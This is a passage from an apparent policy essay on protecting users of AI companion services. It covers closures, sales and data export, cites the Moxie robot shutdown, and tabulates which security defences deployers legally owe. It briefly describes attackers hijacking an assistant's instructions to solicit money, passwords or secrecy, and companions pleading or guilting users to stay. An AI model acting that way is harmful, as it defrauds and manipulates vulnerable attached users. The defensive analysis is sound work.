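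Deployers can also encourage a user's other relationships without weakening the one with the assistant. If the assistant regularly suggests that a user discuss large payments with his daughter or his bank, he gains someone who might recognise a fraud. These suggestions protect him only until an attacker changes the assistant's advice, so he would benefit from forming the habit early.

### When a service closes or changes hands

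Closing a companion service causes the loss that attached users fear most and gives counterfeiters an opportunity. Chinese providers must announce a closure in advance where possible, but California's and New York's companion laws contain no such duty. Wherever the service operates, users need enough notice to save what they want and an official statement of whether the companion will return. Without that statement, they can't tell a genuine successor from a fraudulent offer to restore the companion.

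Attached users also need a copy of their data from which their companion could be restored. Chinese users have a right to copy their conversations, and the GDPR gives Europeans a right to obtain their personal data. Winters and colleagues would require a downloadable copy of the whole chat log, including the chatbot's replies. None of these measures clearly covers everything that would make a restored companion recognisable, such as its hidden character instructions. A deployer may also be unable to hand over the companion's voice if it belongs to an actor or another company.

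In late 2024 Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working. It later helped release software that let owners run a Moxie from their own computers. This spared some children the loss of their robot, but a parent needed the technical skill to set it up and then became responsible for its security.

A deployer that is shutting down its assistant should require strong proof of identity before each export and warn users that the exported file is as sensitive as a diary. It should delete its own copies after a set period. It should also keep its web address for some years, since anyone who bought the address could host a counterfeit assistant where users expect the original.

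A sale may keep the companion running, but it can also pass users' conversations to the buyer, as Character.AI's planned sale would. If the privacy policy ruled out such a transfer, an American bankruptcy court must usually appoint an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy before allowing it. This rule offers little protection if the policy already permits transfers in a sale, as many do. A fair seller would let users delete or export their conversations first, and make the buyer accept the existing security promises. Both companies should announce the change inside the app, because a phisher could also send users a message about a new owner and a new login page.

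### Which defences deployers must provide

The table sorts the main defences by whether the law already requires them. "Argued to be owed" means the reasons above support a duty, but no general law clearly imposes it for adults.

| Defence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable security for stored conversations | Legally required in the EU and China, and in effect in the US | Conversations are sensitive data, and users cannot inspect the servers |
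| Telling users about a serious breach | Legally required in the EU; in US states, only for certain data | People cannot prepare for blackmail or fraud if they do not know about the theft |
| Letting users copy and delete conversations | Legally required in the EU and China, with exceptions | Users can save what they value and reduce what a thief could take |
| Intervening in a major financial loss | Legally required in China for emotional companions | The provider may notice the danger before the bank does |
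| Notice before closure | Legally required in China for emotional companions; argued to be owed elsewhere | Users need time to save records and learn which successor is genuine |
| Passkeys and login alerts for everyone | Argued to be owed | Stolen logins are common, and the cost per user is low for a large service |
| Stronger checks before exports or changes to the assistant's instructions | Argued to be owed | Only the deployer can add them, and they do not require reading conversations |
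| A delay before permanent deletion, with an exception for urgent privacy needs | Argued to be owed | It weakens threats to destroy a companion |
| Blocking the assistant's requests for money, passwords or secrecy | Argued to be owed; partly required for minors under new state laws | A genuine assistant rarely needs to make them |
| Restoring a hijacked assistant and explaining what happened | Argued to be owed | Only the deployer has the earlier copies and the record of changes |
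| Avoiding guilt and pleading to keep users | Argued to be owed; partly required in China and for minors in some states | It may prepare users to give in to an attacker |
| A trusted contact | Optional | It helps some people, but others need protection from their relatives |
| The strictest login settings | Optional | They could lock a forgetful user out for good |
| Visible badges and voice watermarks | Optional | People often fail to notice when they are missing |
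| Routine scanning of all conversations for fraud | Optional at most | It invades privacy and produces many false alarms |
| Making adults less attached | Optional, and only if the user wants it | It takes away something people value, with no evidence that it stops attackers |
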